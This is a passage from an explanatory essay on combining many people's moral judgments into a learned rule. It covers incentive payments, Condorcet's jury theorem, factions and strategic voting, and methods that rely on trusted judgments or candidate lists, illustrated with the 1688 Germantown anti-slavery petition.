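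Payments can also give judges a new reason to lie if the survey chooses each question based on earlier answers. Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, describe an experimenter who raises a cash offer until the participant prefers it to a lottery ticket, then carries out one of the participant's choices at random. A participant who understands this will keep choosing the lottery for a little while after they prefer the cash, to get better offers. For questions about beliefs, they give a method based on a scoring rule that can make the gain from such tricks as small as the experimenter likes, though it requires more questions. A judge in a moral survey with truth-serum payments might similarly steer the survey towards dilemmas where their answers are likely to score well.

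### Charging judges for their influence

Another kind of payment doesn't try to find out whether a report is honest. It charges judges for the effect their reports have on everybody else. Economists call this the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, and Dekel and colleagues apply it to learning a formula from judges' labels. In its most common form, each judge pays

the others' total error under the chosen formula − the smallest total error the others could have had without this judge

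where the designer measures the others' errors against their own reports.

If the earlier panel's honest grades are 20, 40, 50, 60 and 90, a designer who minimises squared error chooses the mean, 52. Without the judge at 60, the mean would be 50 and the other four judges' squared errors would total 2,600. At 52 they total 2,616, so the judge at 60 pays the difference of 16. This judge's own squared error is 64, so the error and payment together come to 80.

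The judge at 60 can still report 100, which moves the mean to exactly 60 and reduces their own error to zero. But the others' error then rises to 3,000, so the judge has to pay 400. Honesty is best because the judge's own error plus the payment equals the whole panel's error minus a fixed amount, and the designer minimises the panel's error when the judge reports honestly.

This works for any measure of error and for formulas with any number of coefficients, including cases where Dekel and colleagues found no good method without payments. It also loses no accuracy, because the designer still uses the formula that fits best. To avoid driving judges away, the designer can pay each judge an amount that doesn't depend on that judge's reports.

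The main drawback of using this method for moral judgment is that richer judges can buy more influence. The proof assumes that every judge considers one unit of squared error as bad as paying one unit of money. If the judge at 60 is rich and minds the payment only half as much, this judge's best report is 66.7, which moves the mean to 53.3. A poor judge with the same convictions would do best to report less than 60. This is a serious fault if the aim is to give everyone's moral views equal weight, and it also does little to help a designer who wants the correct standard.

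VCG payments don't stop coalitions. If the judge at 60 reports 70 and the judge at 90 reports 100, the mean rises from 52 to 56. Both pay more, but the mean is now closer to their true views. Each judge's total loss, which is the payment plus the squared distance between the mean and their true view, falls from 80 to 65 for the judge at 60 and from 1,805 to 1,640 for the judge at 90. Each judge's exaggeration makes the other's report less extreme by comparison, so the other pays less for the same result. Dekel and colleagues note this weakness and add that collecting money from internet users may be completely impractical.

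### Giving accurate judges more weight

Some judges want influence more than money, so a designer could reward those who have been right in the past by giving them more weight. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) studies experts who forecast a series of yes/no events and want as much weight as possible in the next round.

A standard method reduces each expert's weight according to their error, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The rescaling creates an incentive to lie, even if the errors come from a proper scoring rule. Suppose one expert thinks an event has a 50% chance, and at least two others all say 0%. If the event happens, the others lose a lot of weight, so any weight the first expert keeps becomes a larger share of the total. This expert therefore gains more from being accurate if the event happens, and does best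 by reporting a chance above 50%.

Freeman and colleagues replace the two steps with one:

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (expert's error − weighted average error))

Here η is a small number that controls how fast the weights change. The weights always add up to 1 without rescaling, and an expert's new weight falls linearly as their own error rises. An expert therefore maximizes their expected weight by minimizing their expected error, which under a proper scoring rule means reporting honestly.

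The method also learns which experts to trust. After *T* events with *K* experts, its expected total error exceeds that of the best single expert by at most 2√(T ln K). With 100 experts and 10,000 events, that limit is about 0.04 per event, where the largest possible error is 1. On forecasts of 267 American football games, the new method did almost exactly as well as the standard one. Both methods used the same reports, so the comparison does not measure any benefit from more honest reporting.

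The guarantee covers experts who think only one round ahead. In Freeman and colleagues' examples of experts who plan further ahead, the gain from lying is tiny. Their second method keeps such experts honest by holding a lottery after each event, in which more accurate experts have a better chance of winning, and then following whoever has won most often. It was less accurate than the first on the football data.

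Like any scoring rule, both methods need an observed outcome after every round, which is a problem for moral judgment. Using the majority's verdict as the outcome would bring back the incentive to conform that appeared on Community Notes. The methods are more useful for factual questions within a moral decision, such as how long a patient is likely to live after a kidney transplant, though predicting survival well doesn't show that a doctor has good judgment about who deserves the kidney.

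Assuming that experts want influence fits a moral faction better than assuming that they want money, but a faction wants influence for a purpose. Its members could forecast honestly for months to gain weight, then use it all on the one case they care about. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that experts care about their future weight, not the result of the current round.

A designer without an answer key could send a random sample of cases to a trusted panel and score judges on how well they predict its verdicts. Judges who want money or weight would then report what they expect the panel to say, even when they think the panel is wrong. This is acceptable if the designer wants the panel's considered view as the standard and is using the judges only to estimate it more cheaply, but it defeats the purpose if the designer was asking the public because no panel could be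 trusted to decide.

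## Whether the rule still matches the intended moral concept

An aggregation rule that keeps every judge honest will still reproduce a prejudice that most of them share. A designer who wants the learned rule to match an intended moral concept therefore needs some reason to think honest judgments reflect that concept.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known reason for trusting a majority comes from the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose a yes/no question has one correct answer, each judge finds it with the same probability, above 1/2, and the judges' errors are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Then as an odd-numbered panel grows, the chance that its majority is right rises toward 1. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 judges is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about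 98%. This happens because the share of correct votes in a very large panel is almost always close to 60%, which is a majority.

The theorem requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that this need not be an objective moral fact. It can be a standard that a society has already constructed, as long as that standard doesn't depend on who votes or how. But if a designer defines the right answer as whatever the panel decides, the panel is right by definition, and the theorem adds no information about its accuracy.

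Dietrich and List extend the result to medians. They call a judge competent on a question if the judge's chances of not grading too low and of not grading too high are each better than even. If judges are competent, equally reliable and independent, the probability that the median grade is exactly right increases with the size of the panel and approaches 1.

This is less demanding than it sounds, because the median can be right even when most judges are wrong. Suppose each of 101 judges independently picks the correct grade on a ten-step scale 20% of the time, grades too low 40% of the time and too high 40% of the time. The median is wrong only if at least 51 judges err in the same direction. The chance of that is about 2% for each direction, so the median is exactly right about 96% of the time.

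The condition is harder to meet at the ends of the scale. If an act deserves the worst possible grade, judges can only err towards leniency, so each judge has to give exactly that grade more than half the time. Dietrich and List note that a designer who knows that judges are too lenient can use a higher quantile instead of the median. To do this, the designer has to know roughly how lenient they are.

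### How a faction or a shared bias defeats the theorem

In a very large panel, judges don't all have to be equally good, as long as their average chance of being right exceeds 1/2. Faction members who always vote for the wrong answer lower that average. If honest judges are right 60% of the time and the other 20% of the panel always votes wrongly, the average falls to 48%.

| Share of the panel that always votes wrongly | Majority right, 101 judges | 1,001 judges | 10,001 judges |
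| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 81% | Over 99% | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 33% | 8% | Almost 0% |

The threshold for these judges is a faction of one sixth, as in the earlier formula for flipping a majority. If the faction is larger than that, adding more judges while its share stays the same makes the wrong verdict more certain. Real factions usually do less damage than this, because a group with a fixed agenda will sometimes push for the right answer.

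Honest people can do just as much damage if they copy one another. Suppose each judge adopts a respected commentator's opinion 25% of the time and otherwise thinks independently, and that both the commentator and the independent judgments are right 60% of the time. When the commentator is wrong, each judge has only a 45% chance of being right (0.75 × 0.6), so a large panel is almost always wrong too. The panel is almost always right when the commentator is right, so even a million judges are no more reliable than the commentator alone. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) traces this result to work from 1989 showing that one very influential source can limit a group's accuracy, however large the group.

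Judges can also make the same mistakes without talking to each other, because they share a culture, a language or a misleading piece of evidence. Dietrich and List allow for this by assuming only that judges tend to be competent, meaning that circumstances that help them are at least as common as circumstances that mislead them equally strongly. Suppose a society's habits of thought give each person a 70% chance of being right on 70% of moral questions and a 30% chance on the rest. One person is then right 58% of the time. Larger panels do better, but they can never be right more than 70% of the time, because adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the remaining questions. Adding judges from a different background would help more than adding judges from the same one.

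The size of the majority gives some evidence about whether the theorem's assumptions hold. If each judge is right with probability *p*, and the majority leads by *d* votes, the majority is correct with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

provided both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) applies this formula to a panel of 14 members who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six.

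If a panel of 10,000 judges splits 5,100 to 4,900, the formula implies that the majority is almost certainly right, even if each judge is right only 60% of the time. But independent judges of that quality would cast about 6,000 correct votes and would practically never split so closely. Large panels often split almost evenly on contested moral questions. Such a split is evidence that the judges are barely better than chance, share some bias or include a faction, so the designer shouldn't apply the formula to it.

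### Judges who misreport because they want the right answer

Jury theorems usually assume that judges who want a correct verdict will report what they believe. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that this assumption can fail even when all voters share the same goal. A vote matters only when it is decisive, and when it is, that reveals something about what the other voters think.

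Suppose twelve judges must decide whether an act is wrong, and the panel condemns it only if all twelve agree. Both answers are equally likely at the start, and each judge's private impression is right 80% of the time. They all want to condemn the act only if they are at least 90% sure it is wrong.

A judge whose impression is that the act is permissible can change the verdict only if the other eleven all vote "wrong". If those eleven are honest, eleven of the twelve impressions are that the act is wrong, which makes the odds more than a million to one that it is. The judge should therefore vote "wrong", against their own impression.

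But if everyone always voted "wrong", the votes would carry no information and judges would do better to go back to their own impressions. In the stable outcome, judges who think the act is wrong always vote "wrong", and those who think it is permissible still vote "wrong" about 58% of the time.

| Voting rule and behaviour | Condemns a permissible act | Fails to condemn a wrong act |
| --- | --- | --- |
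| Unanimity, everyone honest | 4 in a billion | 93% |
| Unanimity, everyone strategic | 0.7% | 65% |
| Seven votes out of twelve, everyone honest | 0.4% | 2% |

With a seven-vote threshold, honest voting is stable. A judge's vote is decisive only when the other eleven split six to five in favour of "wrong". If the judge's own impression is that the act is wrong, the split becomes seven to five, which makes it 94% certain that the act is wrong and is enough to condemn it. The opposite impression produces a six-six tie, which is not enough. Once judges vote strategically, the unanimity rule makes more errors of both kinds than the seven-vote rule, even though it looks more cautious.

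Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) proved in *Convicting the Innocent* that unanimity can have this effect on juries, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person. In the example, the chance of condemning a permissible act rises from 0.5% with six judges to 0.8% with 24. The earlier result that no judge can manipulate a unanimity rule still holds for judges who want the panel to share their verdict, but it doesn't cover judges who would rather the panel be right than agree with them.

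Majority voting can have the same problem when one kind of evidence is more reliable than the other. Deng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, describe landlords voting on a housing tax that they want only if it will raise rents. If it will raise rents, 90% of them expect a rise, but if it will lower rents, 40% still do. Honest voting works well in a large electorate, because the tax gets about 90% of the votes in the first case and 40% in the second. But suppose one of eleven landlords expects a rise and the other ten split evenly. That split is 135 times as likely if the tax will lower rents, so the landlord should still vote against it.

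People do sometimes reason this way. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people faced a choice like a jury's. Under a unanimity rule, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed towards innocence. The theory predicted individual votes fairly well but group decisions less accurately.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues, though, that one vote in a survey of thousands is so unlikely to be decisive that even a slight preference for telling the truth should outweigh the incentive for this kind of strategy. The strategy is a more realistic concern for an ethics committee of twelve, which can choose a threshold that makes honesty stable or let its members share their impressions before voting.

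Sharing impressions is less useful when members want opposite things. Deng and colleagues also consider landlords and tenants voting together on the tax, which each group would want exactly when the other would reject it. If the groups are too close in size, then under mild assumptions no voting method has a stable outcome that gives the larger group what it would choose if it knew the tax's effect. Moral panels can face the same difficulty when members disagree about values and hold different factual evidence, because the smaller group has a reason to hide what it knows.

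### Why reports can't separate reformers from liars

Suppose 70 judges grade an act at 20 for wrongness and 30 grade it at 90. There are at least two possible explanations. In the first, the thirty are moral reformers who have noticed a serious wrong that the others overlook, and the correct grade is 90. In the second, the correct grade is 20, and somebody has paid the thirty to exaggerate. The argument that no aggregation rule can handle both cases correctly has three steps:

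1. The aggregation rule uses only the reports.
2. Sincere reformers and a lying faction can submit identical reports.
3. The rule therefore gives the same result in both cases, so it can't accept the reformers' view and reject the faction's.

Any grade the rule produces is at least 35 points from the correct one in at least one of the two cases. Picking the grade at random doesn't help, because the average error is still at least 35 points in at least one case. The median is 20, which is correct if the thirty are liars but off by 70 points if they are reformers. A designer who uses the median is in effect betting that the majority is right, which Condorcet's theorem supports when its assumptions hold.

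Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, make a similar argument about people who rate the quality of online content. If fewer than half of the raters are reliable, dishonest raters can behave exactly like the reliable ones, except that they shuffle which items get which ratings. The data then contain two equally consistent and plausible groups, and nothing in the ratings shows which to trust.

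Such reformers have existed. In 1688 four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, petitioned their fellow Quakers to stop keeping slaves. The local meeting passed the petition to a regional one, which passed it to the yearly meeting, which declined to decide. Prominent Quakers, including William Penn, owned slaves. In 1776 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting forbade its members to own slaves. If a designer had polled Pennsylvania's Quakers in 1688, the petitioners would have been a handful of outliers. Merchants who didn't care about slavery but wanted to raise a competitor's costs could have given the same answers.

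This case doesn't show that small minorities are usually right, because people remember the dissenters whom later generations agreed with and forget most of the others.

### How strong the argument is

The first step is often false in practice, because designers have information besides the reports. They may know when accounts were created, which ones share a computer and which always vote together. This helps catch one person using many accounts, but it does so by detecting coordination, and sincere reformers coordinate too. The four petitioners signed a single document, so a filter for suspiciously similar votes might well have removed them. The argument also applies to the truth serum, because judges' predictions are themselves reports.

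The second step is hard to deny for a single question, since anyone can tick the same box, but it is less secure for a long survey. A merchant who pretends to oppose slavery has to work out what a sincere opponent would say about a hundred other cases, including some where the answer would hurt the merchant's own business. Some factions won't have the patience or knowledge to do this, but a faction that cares about only one kind of case can answer all the others honestly.

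If the rule uses the median rather than the mean, a designer has less reason to suspect that the thirty grades of 90 are exaggerated, because a median doesn't reward exaggeration. The thirty judges could still be saboteurs, paid recruits or people who exaggerate even when it makes no difference.

The argument also rules out only a guarantee. If a designer knows from experience that nine out of ten blocs like this one are sincere, it is reasonable to guess that the next one is too, although the guess will sometimes be wrong. But few designers have such a record for moral questions, and a faction that learns about the policy will exploit it.

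The most serious objection is that the argument considers only sincere judges who are right and liars who are wrong. The slaveholders who ignored the petition may have been sincere, while merchants who opposed slavery only to hurt a competitor would have pushed the rule in the right direction. A perfect lie detector would help a designer who wants to represent the judges' views, but a designer who wants the correct standard would still have to decide which sincere group to believe.

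### A small set of trusted judgments

The designer can break the tie by judging a few cases personally or by asking trusted people to judge them. Steinhardt and colleagues describe a method that uses a few such judgments when some fraction of the raters, possibly a minority, roughly agrees with the designer about which items are better. The method first uses the ratings to find large groups of people with similar rankings. If reliable raters make up at least 30% of all raters, there can be at most three separate groups of that size. The designer then rates a random sample of items and follows the group that agrees best with those ratings.

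The number of items the designer has to rate doesn't grow with the size of the survey. If half of the items are good and the designer accepts an average loss of 0.1 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, the formula gives about 200 items, leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. Each rater would have to rate about 740,000, which isn't feasible in any survey, though Steinhardt and colleagues say this number is probably higher than necessary. The designer should also rate the sample after everyone else has finished, so that dishonest raters can't adapt to it.

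*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) shows how to recover correct answers when an even smaller minority of judges is reliable. Suppose each judge answers yes or no on two random cases, and more than a quarter of the judges are reliable and make no mistakes. Any two cases have four possible combinations of answers. With enough judges, the correct combination will make up more than a quarter of the responses, whatever the other judges do. The designer can therefore rule out every combination that makes up a quarter or less, and there is always at least one such combination. Doing this for every pair of cases leaves few broadly different sets of answers. A fixed number of trusted answers is then enough to recover almost all the correct ones, however many cases there are.

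If each judge answers *r* cases and reliable judges err with probability *e*, the reliable share has to exceed

1/(2 − 2e)^r

If each judge answers ten cases and reliable judges make no errors, the limit is one reliable judge in 1,024. If reliable judges err 20% of the time, it is about one in 110. At or below this limit, the other judges can make every combination of answers equally common, so the data contain no information. The drawback is that the number of judges needed grows roughly as the total number of cases to the power *r*, where *r* is the number of cases each judge answers. For 1,000 cases, that means about a million judges if each answers two, but 10³⁰ if each answers ten.

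Meister and Valiant present their method as a way to recover a chosen group's opinions, not as a way to find the truth. In their main example, a company wants to know what students like, but its large survey didn't record who was a student. The company hires a few students to evaluate some random products, and the method then recovers the students' opinions of nearly all the products. If the company hired a few pensioners instead, the method could recover the pensioners' opinions from the same data.

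In a moral survey, whoever chooses the trusted judges therefore largely chooses the rule. The large survey supplies detail, but the small set of trusted answers determines whose morality the designer extracts from it. This can work well if, for example, a hospital has already agreed on its ethical standard and wants to apply it to thousands of cases. But in 1688, the obvious trusted panel for a question about Quaker morals would have been the yearly meeting. A faction could also influence a handful of trusted judges more easily than a million ordinary ones.

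### Learning several rules instead of one

If the designer has nobody to trust, a learning method can produce a short list of candidate rules. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies this approach, called list-decodable learning. The method succeeds if at least one rule on the list is close to what the designer would have learned from the good data alone. For the panel that split between 20 and 90, the list would contain both grades.

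The approach works because bad reports that resemble the good ones can't move the result far, while those that differ greatly form a separate cluster and get their own candidate rule. If the good judges make up a share α of the panel, the aim is a list of about 1/α rules, or at least not vastly more. The candidates also become less precise as α shrinks. When the method estimates an average, Charikar and colleagues' limit on the error grows roughly as 1/√α, so it is about three times as large for a 1% minority as for a 10% minority. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods could produce only fairly rough candidates, and that any rule chosen from such a list with trusted data will be rough too.

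This approach assumes that good judges agree closely enough to form a cluster. The designer also has to decide how small a group deserves a place on the list. Four petitioners on a panel of 4,000 would make up 0.1%, and a list that guaranteed them a place might contain 1,000 rules, most of them produced by cranks, factions and chance. A disciplined faction of any reasonable size can get its own rule onto the list, but it can't remove anybody else's.

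A list postpones the decision about which group is right. A chatbot could present several moral views and leave the choice to the user, but a hospital with one kidney to allocate has to act on one of them. Charikar and colleagues note that the number of trusted judgments needed to choose from a list grows only with the logarithm of its length. If each trusted judgment eliminates half of the candidates, ten are enough to choose among 1,000. Whoever supplies those ten judgments has most of the power over the outcome. But unlike using trusted judgments from the start, this approach lets other people see the rejected candidates and object to the choice.

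The conversion also works in reverse. Suppose five trusted cases would be enough to learn the rule, but the designer has none. The designer can draw many random groups of five reports and learn a rule from each group, treating its reports as trustworthy. If 30% of the reports are good, about one group in 400 will contain only good ones, so a list of somewhat more than 400 rules will probably include one learned only from good reports.

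### Reasons and discussion

Designers can also ask judges to explain their verdicts. Explanations are weak evidence of sincerity, because a faction can copy a reformer's reasons as easily as a reformer's grades. But a reader can assess an argument without knowing whether the person who made it believes it. For example, the Germantown petition appealed to the rule that people should treat others as they would want to be treated, and that argument would have been just as good if the petitioners had not believed it.

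Using reasons this way assumes that somebody can recognise a good moral argument better than they can recognise a correct verdict. This seems plausible for some mistakes, such as a false factual claim or a principle that a judge applies to strangers but not to friends. It is less plausible when the reader has an interest in the answer or shares the prejudice under discussion. The yearly meeting had the petitioners' reasons and still declined to act. Whoever evaluates the reasons holds the power, so a designer who gives that job to a language model gives the power to whoever trained it.

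Feffer and colleagues recommend combining voting with discussion, which lets judges evaluate one another's reasons. Discussion can also help judges meet the competence assumption of jury theorems, because they can pool what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that discussion should improve judgments on the whole, but that it can also spread misleading evidence or start a cascade in which people follow the first confident speaker. Judges who have talked to one another will make more of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement reached separately. A designer can record everyone's judgments before and after they talk to see how much of the agreement the discussion produced.

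Discussion also depends on participants listening and being willing to change their minds. Members of a faction may do neither, and they can speak as often as anyone else. The people who run the discussion decide who takes part, what information participants receive and when the discussion ends. In 1738, Pennsylvania Quakers expelled Benjamin Lay, who had denounced slaveholders in their meetings. Other Quakers, such as John Woolman, kept arguing against slavery as members, and over several decades they helped persuade the rest.

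Thousands of people can't hold one useful conversation, so a designer would have to choose a smaller group. Choosing its members at random prevents the designer from picking people with convenient views and makes it hard for a faction to fill the group with its supporters. But a random group of 50 would probably not have included any of the four petitioners, so somebody would also have had to invite them to speak.
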